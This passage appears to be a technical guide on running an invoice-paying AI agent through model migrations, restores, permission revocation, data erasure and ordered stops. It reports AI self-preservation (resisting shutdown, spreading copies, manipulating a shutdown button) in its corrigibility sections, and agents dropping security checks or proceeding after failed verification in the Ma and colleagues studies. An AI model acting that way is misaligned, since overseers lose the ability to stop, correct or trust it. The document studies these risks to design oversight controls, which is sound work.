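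An unnecessary reset can lose information, because the agent then depends on a handover file that may leave something out. Since nothing visibly fails, a workaround that resets the agent can stay in place for years. Developers can avoid this by recording which model and fault each workaround was for. When the model changes, they can test the agent with and without the workaround.

Some restrictions in the harness are deliberate limits rather than workarounds for the old model's weaknesses. The invoice agent's payment tool refuses unapproved payments because the company wants that limit, and switching to a more capable model is no reason to remove it.

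Other parts of an old harness stop working as soon as the model is replaced. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that force the model to use a particular tool, so a harness that made its model finish every invoice by calling a "record decision" tool would get an error. The developers would have to ask for the record in the prompt and have the harness check that the model provided it.

### Is it still the same agent?

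Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, argue that an agent can stay the same when its model changes. Their design, RIPA, defines the persistent agent as three things:

> P = (I, M, B)

An agent's model, harness and host machine can be replaced, as can the chat accounts through which people reach it. In a valid migration, the agent's recorded identity and its "body" (its code, prompts, tools and policies) keep the same version, while its memory and unfinished work continue from their recorded past. Only one instance may have the authority to carry on.

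To migrate an agent, RIPA stops the old instance, blocks it from acting, and saves and validates a checkpoint. It then connects the new model and loads the saved state. The new instance may start work only after a final check. Zhao and Zhao used their implementation, Enoch, to move an established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code. The checksums of the identity and memory files did not change, and the agent kept all 22 past task numbers. In another test, five agents began a small calculation in Codex, continued it in an AI service called Muse and returned to Codex. A person helped relay the requests, and all five agents succeeded on the first attempt.

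These tests show that the records arrived intact, but not that the agent behaves as it did before. The files in Kang and colleagues' study were identical for every model, so a check of identity and memory files would pass even when a move from Gemma to GLM doubles the violations. It would also pass when Qwen receives Llama's notes, because the notes themselves are unchanged.

Zhao and Zhao say that their results don't establish equivalent behaviour. They define continuity in terms of records and authority, which is useful for determining which instance inherits the invoice agent's open payments and history. But the old model's months of correct payments are not evidence about the new model. The company can keep one set of records for "the invoice agent" and still treat the new model as untested, including when deciding what it may do.

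### Moving the invoice agent to a new model

The company should start preparing before it receives any notice that the model will be retired. It keeps the original emails, invoices and session logs that the agent's memories came from, and records which model wrote each entry. Goyal and Ray recommend encrypting this material, limiting access and setting a deletion date, because a full history contains more private information than notes do. If the embedding model is also changing, the company builds a second index and switches to it only once it contains every entry.

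Next, the company should run both models on past cases and compare their decisions, which it must do before the provider retires the old model. The test set should include ordinary invoices as well as difficult ones, such as duplicates, changed account numbers and withdrawn approvals. Some cases should add pressure, such as a message that the manager is travelling and the supplier needs the money today. Each case should use the memory store as it was when the invoice was handled, because the current store may record how the case ended.

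The company should score the payment request that each model produces, not its account of the payment rules. It should also run the old model more than once to see how much its decisions vary when nothing has changed. Detecting a difference in rare errors takes a large test. If the old model breaks a rule in 2.9% of decisions and the new one in 6.2%, the rates for Gemma and GLM, the company needs roughly 620 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Goyal and Ray's quick 20-question memory check gave estimates that were off by about 10 percentage points on average, so a check that small can justify stopping a migration but not approving one.

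After that, both models can work on new invoices for a few weeks, while only the old one has access to the bank and the mailbox. Before each decision, the harness gives the new model the same information as the old one and records what it would have done, but doesn't carry it out. The new model writes to its own copy of the memory store so that its mistakes don't reach the agent that is paying suppliers. A person then reviews the decisions on which the models disagreed, including some that the old model will have gotten wrong.

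This trial can't show how the new model deals with the results of its own actions, because no supplier receives its emails. So when the new model takes over, it should start with small payments that the manager reviews. The handover follows the same steps as a return from a standby.

The company saves the old model's settings, harness version and index so that it can switch back if necessary. It also needs to test whether the old model can use what the new one has written since the change, because Goyal and Ray's results differed so much with the direction of the switch. If the company does return to the old model, it should keep the current memory, because the old copy would lack every payment and correction made since the new model took over.

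A company can return to the old model only until the provider retires it. If the provider gives 60 days' notice and the company spends 50 of them testing the new model, it has ten days left in which it can still switch back. After that, its fallback has to be another model it has already tested, or accounts staff who can pay the invoices by hand.

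## Permissions after a restore, copy or replacement

When a company restores the invoice agent or moves it to a new model, the agent gets back its records of what people have allowed it to do. A line such as "the manager approved invoice 216" may be a perfect copy of what the harness saved, but it only shows that the permission once existed. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for the software that runs agents, has a rule that a record can be used to explain why the system allowed an earlier action, but never to authorise a new one. The permission itself has to come from a system that the agent can't edit and that a restore doesn't roll back.

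The research on such systems consists mostly of 2026 preprints whose authors tested their own designs on scripted or simulated cases.

### What can change after the save

| Change | Example for the invoice agent | Where to find the current answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | An approval was valid until 5 October, and the restore happens on 6 October | The approval's end date and a reliable clock |
| Revocation | The manager withdraws her approval | The approval service |
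| Use | The agent has already paid with a one-time approval | A record of used approvals |
| New policy | Payments over $5,000 now need two signatures | The company's current rules |
| Change of user | The manager who gave the approval has moved to another department | The staff directory |
| Change of task | The agent could read every mailbox for an audit, which has ended | The agent's current assignment |

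None of these changes alters the saved record, so inspecting the record more closely won't reveal them.

However, a restored agent can keep any preparation that still applies, as long as it checks again whether it may act. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the example of a support agent that prepares a $73 refund while the limit is $80. If the company then lowers the limit to $40, the agent's analysis of what the refund would do is still correct, but the agent may no longer pay it. A change to the look of a dashboard would affect neither the analysis nor the permission.

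Designs differ in how closely an action must match its approval. In Wang's example, cutting the refund to $50 may leave it within the original permission. In a payment test in *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), raising a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the approval, even though the new fee was still under the limit. The stricter rule suits the invoice agent, because an approval that covers only one supplier, account number and amount can't authorize a payment the manager never saw.

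### A one-time approval that comes back

Suppose the manager approves invoice 226, for $800, and the approval service gives the agent a code that it may use once.

1. The harness saves a checkpoint that includes the code.
2. The agent pays the invoice, and the approval service marks the code as used.
3. The server fails, and the harness restores the checkpoint.
4. The agent now holds the code again and has no memory of using it.

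The code's digital signature proves who issued the code and that nobody has altered it. Using the code doesn't change the signature, so a service that checks only the signature will accept the code again. An idempotency key might stop a second payment of invoice 226, but it wouldn't stop the agent from using the code for a different invoice.

Zheng and colleagues, who proposed ACRFence, call this failure "authority resurrection". In their example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and after a rollback the agent reuses the approval to delete another customer's. This can happen by accident, but an employee who can roll the agent back could also cause it on purpose. Each log looks normal by itself, so the company finds the problem only if it compares the approvals with the deletions.

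Zheng and colleagues used a simulated approval service to test whether a used approval could be reused. When the service checked only the signature, both attempts succeeded. When it also kept a record of used approvals, it refused every reuse. More than two attempts would add little here, because an unchanged code passes the same signature check every time. The test doesn't measure how many real services check only signatures.

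A restore can also roll back the record of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. Someone had used a single-use token to take a snapshot of Vault's database. After a restore from that snapshot, the token reappeared and nobody could revoke it. The record of used approvals should therefore be kept outside the recovery boundary, like the effect log. If the company has to restore the approval service itself, it should cancel every outstanding one-time approval and ask the managers again.

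A restored agent may sometimes need to rely on an approval it has already used. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to consider a second supplier. If the harness uses only the restored state, the agent may ask for the same approval twice or pay both suppliers.

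In the researchers' design, the approval stays in a log that the restore doesn't change. When the agent repeats its request, it gets the existing approval, and the school's purchasing rules block a payment to the second supplier. The log must link each request to the approval it used, because otherwise the harness can't tell whether "approve purchase 42" repeats an old request or makes a new one. The researchers prove that two logs with the same requests, actions and approvals can require opposite decisions if the links differ. Their computer-checked proofs and 19 tests of the checking program support its logic but don't show how often agents in real use need it.

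The harness can mishandle a person's answer in the same way. *Resume Means Resume* proposes checking that a resumed agent uses each answer exactly once and takes a different path when given a different answer. It cites bug reports of such failures.

If a crash occurs during the payment, the service may also be unable to determine whether the agent has used the approval. *AID-Guard* (2026) uses up the approval in the same database transaction that issues a permit for one action. If the outside service doesn't reply, the money stays counted against the agent's limit, and the agent gets no second permit. If the outside service can prove that nothing happened, AID-Guard either releases the money or moves it to one replacement permit, but never both. Zhang's design similarly never treats a timeout or crash as evidence that an action failed, and the job waits for a person instead. This sometimes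 wastes a manager's time on an approval she has already given, but treating a timeout or crash as a failure could lead the agent to pay two invoices on one approval.

### Checking permission at the moment of action

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes a general procedure for any restart, in which the system looks up the current state of the outside services and the agent's permissions, compares it with the saved permit, and only then lets the agent act. It also warns against assuming that a permission has ended because some other event has occurred. For example, if the invoice agent buys a software subscription and gets a refund, the login may still work.

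Ma and colleagues measured the effect of rechecking permissions during a session. Their system, ARGUS, lets an agent look for another way to finish a job when a tool fails, but requires the new route to meet the same security conditions as the old one. They compared a static version, which relied on the permission recorded at the start of the session, with a live version, which rechecked it with the host system before each sensitive action.

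The test covered file changes, uploads, database queries and payments, with 448 cases in total. In 112 cases for each version, the permission had changed or become impossible to confirm between planning and action, for example because someone had revoked it, it had expired or it now belonged to a different user. The static version stopped none of these actions, and the live version stopped them all. It also allowed legitimate recovery in all 16 cases where the permission was still valid, and in another 16 of 16 after the agent had refreshed out-of-date evidence.

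The static version rejected forged evidence, repeated use of a plan and actions outside the permitted scope in every case. Its score of zero came from its design, which gave it no way to learn of a revocation. A script, rather than a language model, chose the steps, and the payments went to a small database on the researchers' own machine. The results show that the check works when every action reaches it, but not how quickly a revocation would spread through a large company's systems.

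Telling the model that a check has failed is not enough. In an earlier part of the study, which did use language models, agents still planned to go ahead in 68 runs after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing. The invoice agent's check should therefore run in the payment gateway.

Even with a live check, a withdrawal that arrives a second after the gateway sends the money stops only the next payment.

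The same reasoning applies when someone starts a new copy of an agent from a checkpoint. Zhang's design gives the copy only the permissions that appear in all three of these sets:

> permissions of the copy = (saved in the checkpoint) ∩ (in force now) ∩ (allowed for the task)

Suppose the checkpoint lists permissions to read the mailbox, email suppliers and make payments. The company has since withdrawn the permission to email suppliers, and the copy's task is only to sort incoming invoices. The copy may then only read the mailbox. Zhang's design also drops any permission with a limited number of uses, so a one-time approval never passes to a copy.

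### Two copies of one budget

Checking each copy separately can still allow the copies to exceed the total limit, even when each stays within its own. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units. It produces two successors, and a system that checks them one at a time gives each the same limit as the original, so together they can spend 200.

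Permissions can also combine in harmful ways. If one copy is allowed to read confidential files and the other is allowed to send messages outside the company, together they can leak a file that neither could leak alone.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger that no agent can edit. They designed it for agents that change their own code, but the same problems arise when a company replaces the invoice agent's model or runs two copies of the agent. The ledger records each version of the agent as a separate "generation", with its own number and its parent. Before any protected action, a checking service looks up the agent's generation in the ledger. The rules cover four events.

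**Replacement.** The ledger switches off the old agent and switches on the new one in a single transaction, so the two can never act at the same time. After a crash, the old agent is still in charge unless the transaction had completed, in which case the new one is. While the handover is pending, the old agent can't start any new spending, so the remaining budget stays fixed. The new agent gets at most what the old one had left. In one test, the old agent had spent 90 of 100 units, and its successor could spend only the last 10.

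**Copying.** The original stops, and its copies divide what it had not yet spent:

> total of the copies' budgets ≤ original budget − amount already spent

If the original has used 25 of its 100 units, two copies might split the remaining 75 into 45 and 30. In the researchers' test program, a permission that can't be divided, such as the right to send external email, goes to only one copy. When a copy makes copies of its own, they share its remaining units in the same way, so making more copies can't increase the total.

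**Revocation.** Each generation carries its own label and the label of every ancestor. To revoke a generation and all its descendants, the company adds that generation's label to a permanent list. The service refuses any agent that carries a label on the list, so nobody has to find the descendants first. If a descendant is on a server that has been off for a month, it can start up again, but the service will refuse its first protected action.

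Retiring an agent in an ordinary replacement doesn't put its label on the list, because its successor would then lose its permissions too. If the company wants to keep using a descendant after a revocation, an outside authority must issue a completely new permission. Renaming the agent or deleting its family history doesn't count as a new permission.

**Rollback.** An agent restored from an old version is a new generation, even if every byte of its code matches. It needs new permission, and it doesn't regain any budget that later versions have spent. Suppose the invoice agent has spent $42,000 of its $50,000 October budget when the company restores a checkpoint from October 5, which records only $10,000 of spending. If the payment gateway relied on the checkpoint, the agent could spend another $40,000, bringing the month's total to $82,000. If the gateway uses the ledger instead, the agent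 can spend only the remaining $8,000.

The same rule applies if the company returns to the old model after a failed migration. The old model's permission ended at the handover, so it needs new permission from whoever has the right to put it back into use.

### What the succession protocol assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that their rules hold under ten assumptions. The most important is that every protected action passes through the checking service. The proof therefore doesn't cover payments that a copy of the invoice agent makes with its own bank login. The copy can make these payments without asking the service, and the ledger will still show the money as available.

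Several other assumptions are also hard to meet in practice:

- Nobody can roll back or rewrite the ledger, so restoring it from an old backup would undo the protection.
- The ledger knows the full ancestry of every agent.
- The service sees every detail that matters. If it compares amounts but not account numbers, it will allow a payment to the wrong account.
- The party that certifies a new agent is independent of it. Two reviewers under the agent's own control count as no independent review at all.

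Zhu and Wang wrote 32 cases to test the rules, 14 that should succeed and 18 that should fail. They compared their protocol with simplified versions of four other rules.

| Rule | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Permission lasts as long as the session does | 14 of 32 |
| Any change to the agent cancels its permission | 18 of 32 |
| Revoking a permission cancels those delegated from it | 23 of 32 |
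| Each new agent must stay within a fixed limit | 29 of 32 |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | 32 of 32 |

The first rule allowed all 18 violations, and the second blocked all 14 legitimate changes. The fixed limit did almost as well as the full protocol, but its three errors included the case where two copies share one budget. A company that never runs more than one copy would gain less from the ledger than these scores suggest.

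The researchers also stopped the program at 16 points during a handover. After each restart, exactly one agent was active, the old one in 12 cases and the new one in 4. A separate checking program accepted all 64 original test records and rejected 28 that the researchers had altered.

These tests show that the program follows its own rules in the cases its designers chose. The crash test covered files on one machine, not a ledger spread over several. The program also doesn't verify callers' identities, which any real payment system would have to do. Zhu and Wang connected it to two public agent systems, but they tried only one modified or descended agent on each and kept the ledger outside the original software.

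### When the authorisation service is down

If every payment needs a live check, a restored agent can't pay anyone until the authorisation service is available. In the standby example, two instances with some shared failures were both down for about 9.5 hours a year. If the authorisation service is down for a further 0.1% of the year, at other times, that adds nearly nine hours, for a total of about 18 hours without payments. A faster takeover doesn't shorten the authorisation service's downtime.

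The company can't leave the model to decide what to do in the meantime. Ma and colleagues made protective services fail while seven language models worked on ordinary tasks. In the database tasks, the failing service checked the agent's access, and in 18 of 81 runs the agent then queried the data without that check. Across all the tasks in this part of the study, agents dropped a protection after a failure in 50 runs. They still produced the requested result in 39 of those, so a person who looked only at the results would have missed most of the cases where a protection was dropped.

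When the authorisation service is unavailable, the safest policy is to refuse every protected action until it returns. ARGUS did this in all 16 such cases. Zhu and Wang adopt the same rule, so missing information never becomes permission just because time has passed.

Refusal leaves work unfinished, however. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues compared a version of ARGUS that only blocked unsafe actions with one that also guided the agent towards a safe alternative. While a protective service was failing, DeepSeek Flash safely completed 28 of 36 tasks with blocking alone and 35 of 35 with guidance. GPT-4o mini went from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33, although that gain could be due to chance. Neither version let an agent act without the required protection.

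The guidance helped because the agent could meet the same condition in another way, such as by checking a file with a second scanner. The agent has no such substitute for a revoked permission. If only the approval service records whether the manager has withdrawn her approval, the agent can't tell from its own records. It could ask her directly, but the payment gateway would need a secure way to confirm her reply.

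The alternative to refusing everything is to decide in advance on a limited set of actions that the agent may take during an outage. For the invoice agent, a reasonable division would be:

| Action during the outage | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match invoices already in the workspace to orders | Yes | It has no external effect |
| Draft emails and prepare payments without sending them | Yes | The gateway can check them later |
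| Read new mail | Usually not | The company may have withdrawn access to the mailbox |
| Send a fraud alert to the bank | Yes | Delay could cost far more than a false alarm |
| Pay an invoice | No, or only from a small reserve | The approval may no longer be valid |

Zhu and Wang say any such fallback "needs its own explicit allocation". For example, before any outage, the company could set aside $500 of the agent's $50,000 as a reserve. The main limit then falls to $49,500, so the total stays the same. The payment gateway has to count what the agent spends from the reserve, because a restore would reset a count kept inside the agent to zero. If there are two instances, they must share the $500 or have $250 each.

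If the company revokes the agent's permission during the outage and the revocation hasn't reached the gateway, the reserve also limits what the agent can misspend to $500. An end date limits the risk further. Zhu and Wang point to an existing scheme in which an agent's credentials lapse unless its parent regularly proves that it is still running, so a revoked agent can continue only for a short, known period. A shorter period reduces the possible loss but makes the agent stop sooner in an ordinary outage.

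A reserve is probably not worth the trouble for the invoice agent, whose payments can wait a few hours. It makes more sense for an agent that keeps a website running, because a small purchase of extra server capacity could prevent a much larger loss. In either case, once the authorisation service is running again, the gateway should report any spending from the reserve and check the approval for every payment the agent prepared during the outage.

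## Who owns an agent's records and copies, and who may restart it

Contracts and data protection law largely determine who may keep, copy or delete an agent's records. Most research on who may restart an agent after someone has stopped it is theoretical and older than today's agents. A payment gateway can check whether a restored agent may pay an invoice, but it can't determine who may control the agent's records or restart it.

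### Who has a claim to what

An agent's files rarely have a single owner. The developer of a model has the main claim to its weights, even when a company runs an open-weight copy under a licence. The company that operates the invoice agent has the main claim to its own prompts, payment rules, task records and logs. If the company uses a provider's harness, the provider keeps its rights in that software. People whose details appear in the records have rights over that data wherever it is stored.

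These claims overlap most in the memory store. Suppose one entry reads, "Pay Ana Ruiz, photographer, into account A. She answers email slowly while her father is in hospital." The company needs the account number to pay her, but it has no obvious need for the second sentence, which also concerns her father. The provider's software may have extracted both sentences from an email, and the only copy may be on the provider's servers. Each entry should therefore record whom it concerns, why the company keeps it, its source and its dates.

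### When an employee leaves

Suppose Priya, who set up the invoice agent and approved its payments, leaves the company. The company revokes her logins and chooses someone else to approve payments, but the agent's records still contain a lot of information from her and about her.

| Record | What the company can reasonably do |
|---|---|
| Supplier facts and payment procedures she gave the agent | Keep them as part of the company's work |
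| Her past approvals | Keep them for the accounts, but never treat them as permission for a new payment |
| Her preferences, such as short summaries | Delete them, so that her successor can choose |
| Personal remarks, such as a medical appointment | Delete them |

Priya's employment contract and national law may change some of these answers. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may also let her take some data with her. The right, as set out in GDPR.eu's *Art. 20 GDPR Right to data portability*, covers personal data that she "has provided" and requires a format that software can read. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 20* adds that the right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract. It might therefore cover preferences she typed in, but probably not the agent's conclusion that she approves invoices fastest on Mondays. It doesn't cover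 the suppliers' bank details, because they aren't about her.

The company is in a weaker position if Priya ran the agent under her personal account, because it can't log in to get its payment records and may lose them when she closes the account. Using a company account from the start avoids this.

### When the contract with a provider ends

If the company leaves the provider that hosts its agent, it needs to take the agent's records. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025 according to Internet and Technology Law's *The EU Data Act*, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. The official text on EUR-Lex defines "exportable data" as the input and output data, including metadata, that a customer's use of the service generates or helps to generate. It excludes anything protected by the provider's or a third party's intellectual property rights or trade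 secrets.

The invoice agent's emails, task records and session logs seem to fit that definition. The definition doesn't mention agent memories, but those that the provider's software extracted from these records probably fit too, because the company's use of the service helped to generate them. The provider keeps its weights and harness. It is less clear whether the company can claim the search index, but it can rebuild the index from the text. Some hosted agents may not count as a "data processing service", which the Act defines as on-demand access to shared, scalable computing resources, so the company should ask the provider to confirm in the contract that its agent does.

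Article 25 of the Act sets out what the contract must contain. The version published by the law firm Hannes Snellman includes:

- a notice period of no more than two months
- a complete list of the data and digital assets that the customer can move
- a list of any data about the service's internal workings that the provider withholds as trade secrets, which must not impede or delay the switch
- at least 30 calendar days in which to retrieve data

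Another law firm, Loyens & Loeff, says the 30 days begin when the agreed transition period ends. If the provider can't complete the move in the normal time for technical reasons, it must explain why within 14 working days of the request. It can then take up to seven months but must keep the service running, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX. The customer may also extend the transition once.

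The company can't use these rights to recover anything the service has already deleted, such as the messages behind old memories. An export that lacks dates or the links between entries can also be hard to use, even if it contains every sentence. Well before it leaves, the company should test an export of the memory store by loading it into a different system. It should also check the current law, because the European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks up those changes line by line.

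### Erasure and backups

Suppose Ana Ruiz stops working for the company and asks it to delete her data. The company must reply without undue delay and within a month, according to the GDPR recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure on any of six grounds, listed in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the board of European data protection authorities:

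- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- She withdraws her consent, and the company has no other legal basis for using the data.
- She successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing.
- The company used the data unlawfully.
- A law requires the company to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

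The company can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research in the public interest, or legal claims. For example, it may have to keep Ana's paid invoices for tax purposes. That doesn't justify keeping the remark about her father in the agent's memory, or her account number once the company owes her nothing. In one case in the report, Malta's authority ordered a car insurer to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy, because no law required the insurer to keep it. A supplier who sent the company a quote but never received an order might make the same request.

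Backups make erasure harder. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, using a questionnaire that 764 organisations answered. Half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no specific procedure for backups and waited for new copies to overwrite old ones.

The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is not always advisable, because an organisation needs an intact copy after an attack. It says organisations that don't edit their backups should keep track of erasure requests and comply with them on restored systems, as far as possible. Some organisations replace the personal data in a backup with random characters, which the EDPB lists as good practice. Write-once storage prevents this replacement until the lock expires.

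The recommendations are not binding, and they leave open how quickly a company must remove data from its backups. The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. Until then, a company that keeps monthly copies for a year can't be sure that letting them expire removes the data soon enough.

### Reapplying deletions after a restore

The company can follow the EDPB's advice by keeping a deletion record, a list of what it has erased. Suppose it deletes Ana's entries from the agent's memory on 10 September. On 21 September it discovers the forged account number from the backup example and restores the clean copy from 31 August. That copy still contains Ana's entries, so they return to the agent's memory unless the company deletes them again.

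The deletion record holds the date, Ana's supplier number, the numbers of the deleted entries and the reason, but not the deleted facts. Like the effect log, it must be outside the recovery boundary, because a restored deletion record from 31 August would not mention Ana. The restore then has six steps:

1. Restore the copy to a place the agent can't read.
2. Load the current deletion record from its separate store.
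3. Delete every listed entry that the restored copy contains.
4. Look for other entries that repeat the deleted facts, such as payment templates and old handover notes, and correct or delete them.
5. Rebuild the summaries and the search index from the remaining text.
6. Confirm that a search under Ana's supplier number finds nothing, and only then connect the agent.

Steps 4 and 5 extend the deletion to derived data, as in the repair after the forged email. Ding and colleagues call this deletion propagation. If the agent starts before these steps finish, it may copy a deleted fact into a new entry whose number isn't on the list.

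The company needs each line of the deletion record for as long as any backup could bring the data back:

> earliest date to remove the line = date of deletion + longest time the company keeps a backup

If the company keeps monthly copies for 365 days, Ana's line must stay until 10 September of the following year.

Deleted facts can also return without a restore. If Ana's old emails are still in the mailbox, the agent may reread one and save her account number again. The extractor should check the deletion record before it saves anything. If Ana later takes on new work, someone can stop applying her line in that record to new entries but keep applying it to old backups.

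### Failures and ordered stops

Suppose the manager suspects that the agent has been paying forged invoices and shuts it down. The monitor detects three missed heartbeats and, as designed, starts the standby. The standby loads the latest checkpoint and resumes paying invoices, which undoes the manager's decision.

Recovery software assumes that the principal wants the work to continue and that something has prevented it. After a crash, this is usually true. After an ordered stop, it is false, and restarting the agent overrides the person entitled to stop it. The agent's saved state doesn't reveal the difference, because a process that someone has shut down can look exactly like one that crashed. The stop therefore needs a record of its own:

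1. The manager's command first writes a stop record, with her name, the time and the reason, to the lease service.
2. The lease service cancels the agent's lease and refuses to grant another. The payment gateway rejects new payments.
3. The company's software shuts down the agent, its standby and any scheduled restarts.
4. The monitor notices the missing heartbeats, finds the stop record and leaves the standby off.
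5. The agent can start again only after an authorised person clears the record.

The stop record should also be kept outside the recovery boundary, so that restoring an earlier state doesn't cancel the stop. If the monitor can't reach the record, the invoice agent should stay off, because late payments do less harm than forged ones.

| What ended the run | Can software restart the agent? | Who decides |
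|---|---|---|
| A server crash or an outage | Yes, once it has checked unconfirmed payments | The company, in advance |
| The payment gateway detected a breach of the rules | No | The manager |
| The manager ordered a stop | No | The manager, or someone with authority over her decision |
| The provider suspended the account | No | The company and the provider, once they know the reason |
| Nobody knows | Not for payments | A person, after investigating |

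A monitor that checks only whether the model replies may treat a provider's suspension of an agent as an outage. If the monitor then switches the agent to another provider, it may restart an agent that the first provider suspended for doing harm.

An agent can help prepare a restart without having the right to order one. In Zhao and Zhao's design, an agent can help save and check its own state, but people decide whether to deploy it and release its passwords, unless they deliberately delegate those decisions. Neither this design nor Zhu and Wang's ledger can control a separate copy that has its own working credentials, so someone may have to revoke those credentials.

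An order to stop the agent does not require anyone to delete anything. The manager needs the agent's logs to find out which forged invoices it paid, and the company may need them for a legal claim.

### Why an agent might resist being stopped

These controls are harder to maintain if the agent works against them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to do so whatever its goal, even without a survival instinct. A system that chooses actions to achieve a goal will compare their likely results, and actions that keep it running will usually score higher because it can do nothing more for the goal once it is off. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that would resist being unplugged because it couldn't win games while off.

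*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that such a system would store its data redundantly, spread copies of itself over different places and create other agents to pursue the same goal. A company would set up the same backups and standbys, but for its own benefit.

Omohundro says these tendencies are present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he is warning designers, not predicting how every system will behave. His argument also assumes an agent that pursues a goal consistently and can foresee and influence its own shutdown, which may not be a good description of a language model that reads invoices. An agent with a limited goal, such as finishing today's batch, has less reason to keep running than one with an open-ended goal. But some language models have shown self-preserving behaviour in tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly in artificial scenarios.

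### What accepting a shutdown requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such an agent tolerates being changed or turned off and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it creates new agents. For the narrower problem of a shutdown button, they set five requirements for the agent's goals:

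1. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It should have no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It should have no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It should create other agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are in tension. One obvious approach is to reward the agent for its normal work while the button is unpressed, and for shutting down once someone presses it. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points to the agent and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent can change this chance to 10% or 90%, but doing so reduces the value of its normal work by 1 point. The table gives the expected value of each choice for three shutdown rewards.

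| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If the agent gets a reward of 2 when the button is pressed, it does best by obstructing the button, but if the reward is 20, it does best by getting someone to press it, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Only a reward that matches the value of normal work removes both incentives, and it leaves the agent indifferent to the button, with no reason to spend effort repairing one that breaks.

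Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for tricks the penalties don't cover. They knew of no solution that met all five requirements. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) later proposed, in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, making shutdown the agent's only final goal. This removes the reason to avoid the button but seems to invite the manipulation that the third requirement forbids. They argue that designers can overcome this problem.

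### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that is designed to do what the human wants but is uncertain what that is, so the human's decision to stop it is useful information. The agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the invoice agent is deciding whether to continue with a batch. Continuing is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the manager knows which value is correct.

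> continue without asking = (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2
>
> switch off = 0
>
> let the manager decide = (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The agent does best by deferring, because the manager allows the good batches and stops the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

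The game also gives a reason to treat ordered stops differently from crashes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a human's decision to press the switch with a random event such as lightning. If lightning stops the agent, the chance that continuing would do harm is still 40%. If the well-informed manager stops it, that chance rises to 100%, and continuing is worth −20. Even if she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, the chance is about 86%, and continuing is worth about −16. Software that restarts the agent in both cases ignores the evidence of harm that an ordered stop provides.

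### When deferring is not the best choice

The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The next table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −20 but varies the agent's confidence that continuing is good. The last column assumes that the manager is equally likely to misjudge good and bad batches.

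| Chance that continuing is good | Continue without asking | Defer to a well-informed manager | Gain over the next best option | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

A more confident agent gains less from deferring to people, so fewer human errors are enough to make it act alone. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring on large payments.

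Asking also takes time, which the basic game leaves out. The "gain" column shows the largest loss from this delay at which asking is still worthwhile. An agent that is 99% sure would ask only if the loss were less than 0.2.

Overconfidence is a more serious problem because it makes both of these objections look stronger than they are. Suppose the agent believes it is 99% likely to be right, when the true figure is 60%, and expects the manager to be wrong 5% of the time. It calculates that acting alone is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts alone. At the true figure of 60%, acting alone is worth −2 and deferring 5.3.

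Making the agent less certain only partly solves the problem, because an agent that is too unsure can't choose sensible actions to propose. An invoice agent that asks about every line saves no time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff. The agent must also be uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It might learn that drugs produce it and then resist anyone who tries to turn it off. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) constructs cases in which programmers' errors in the reward model remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

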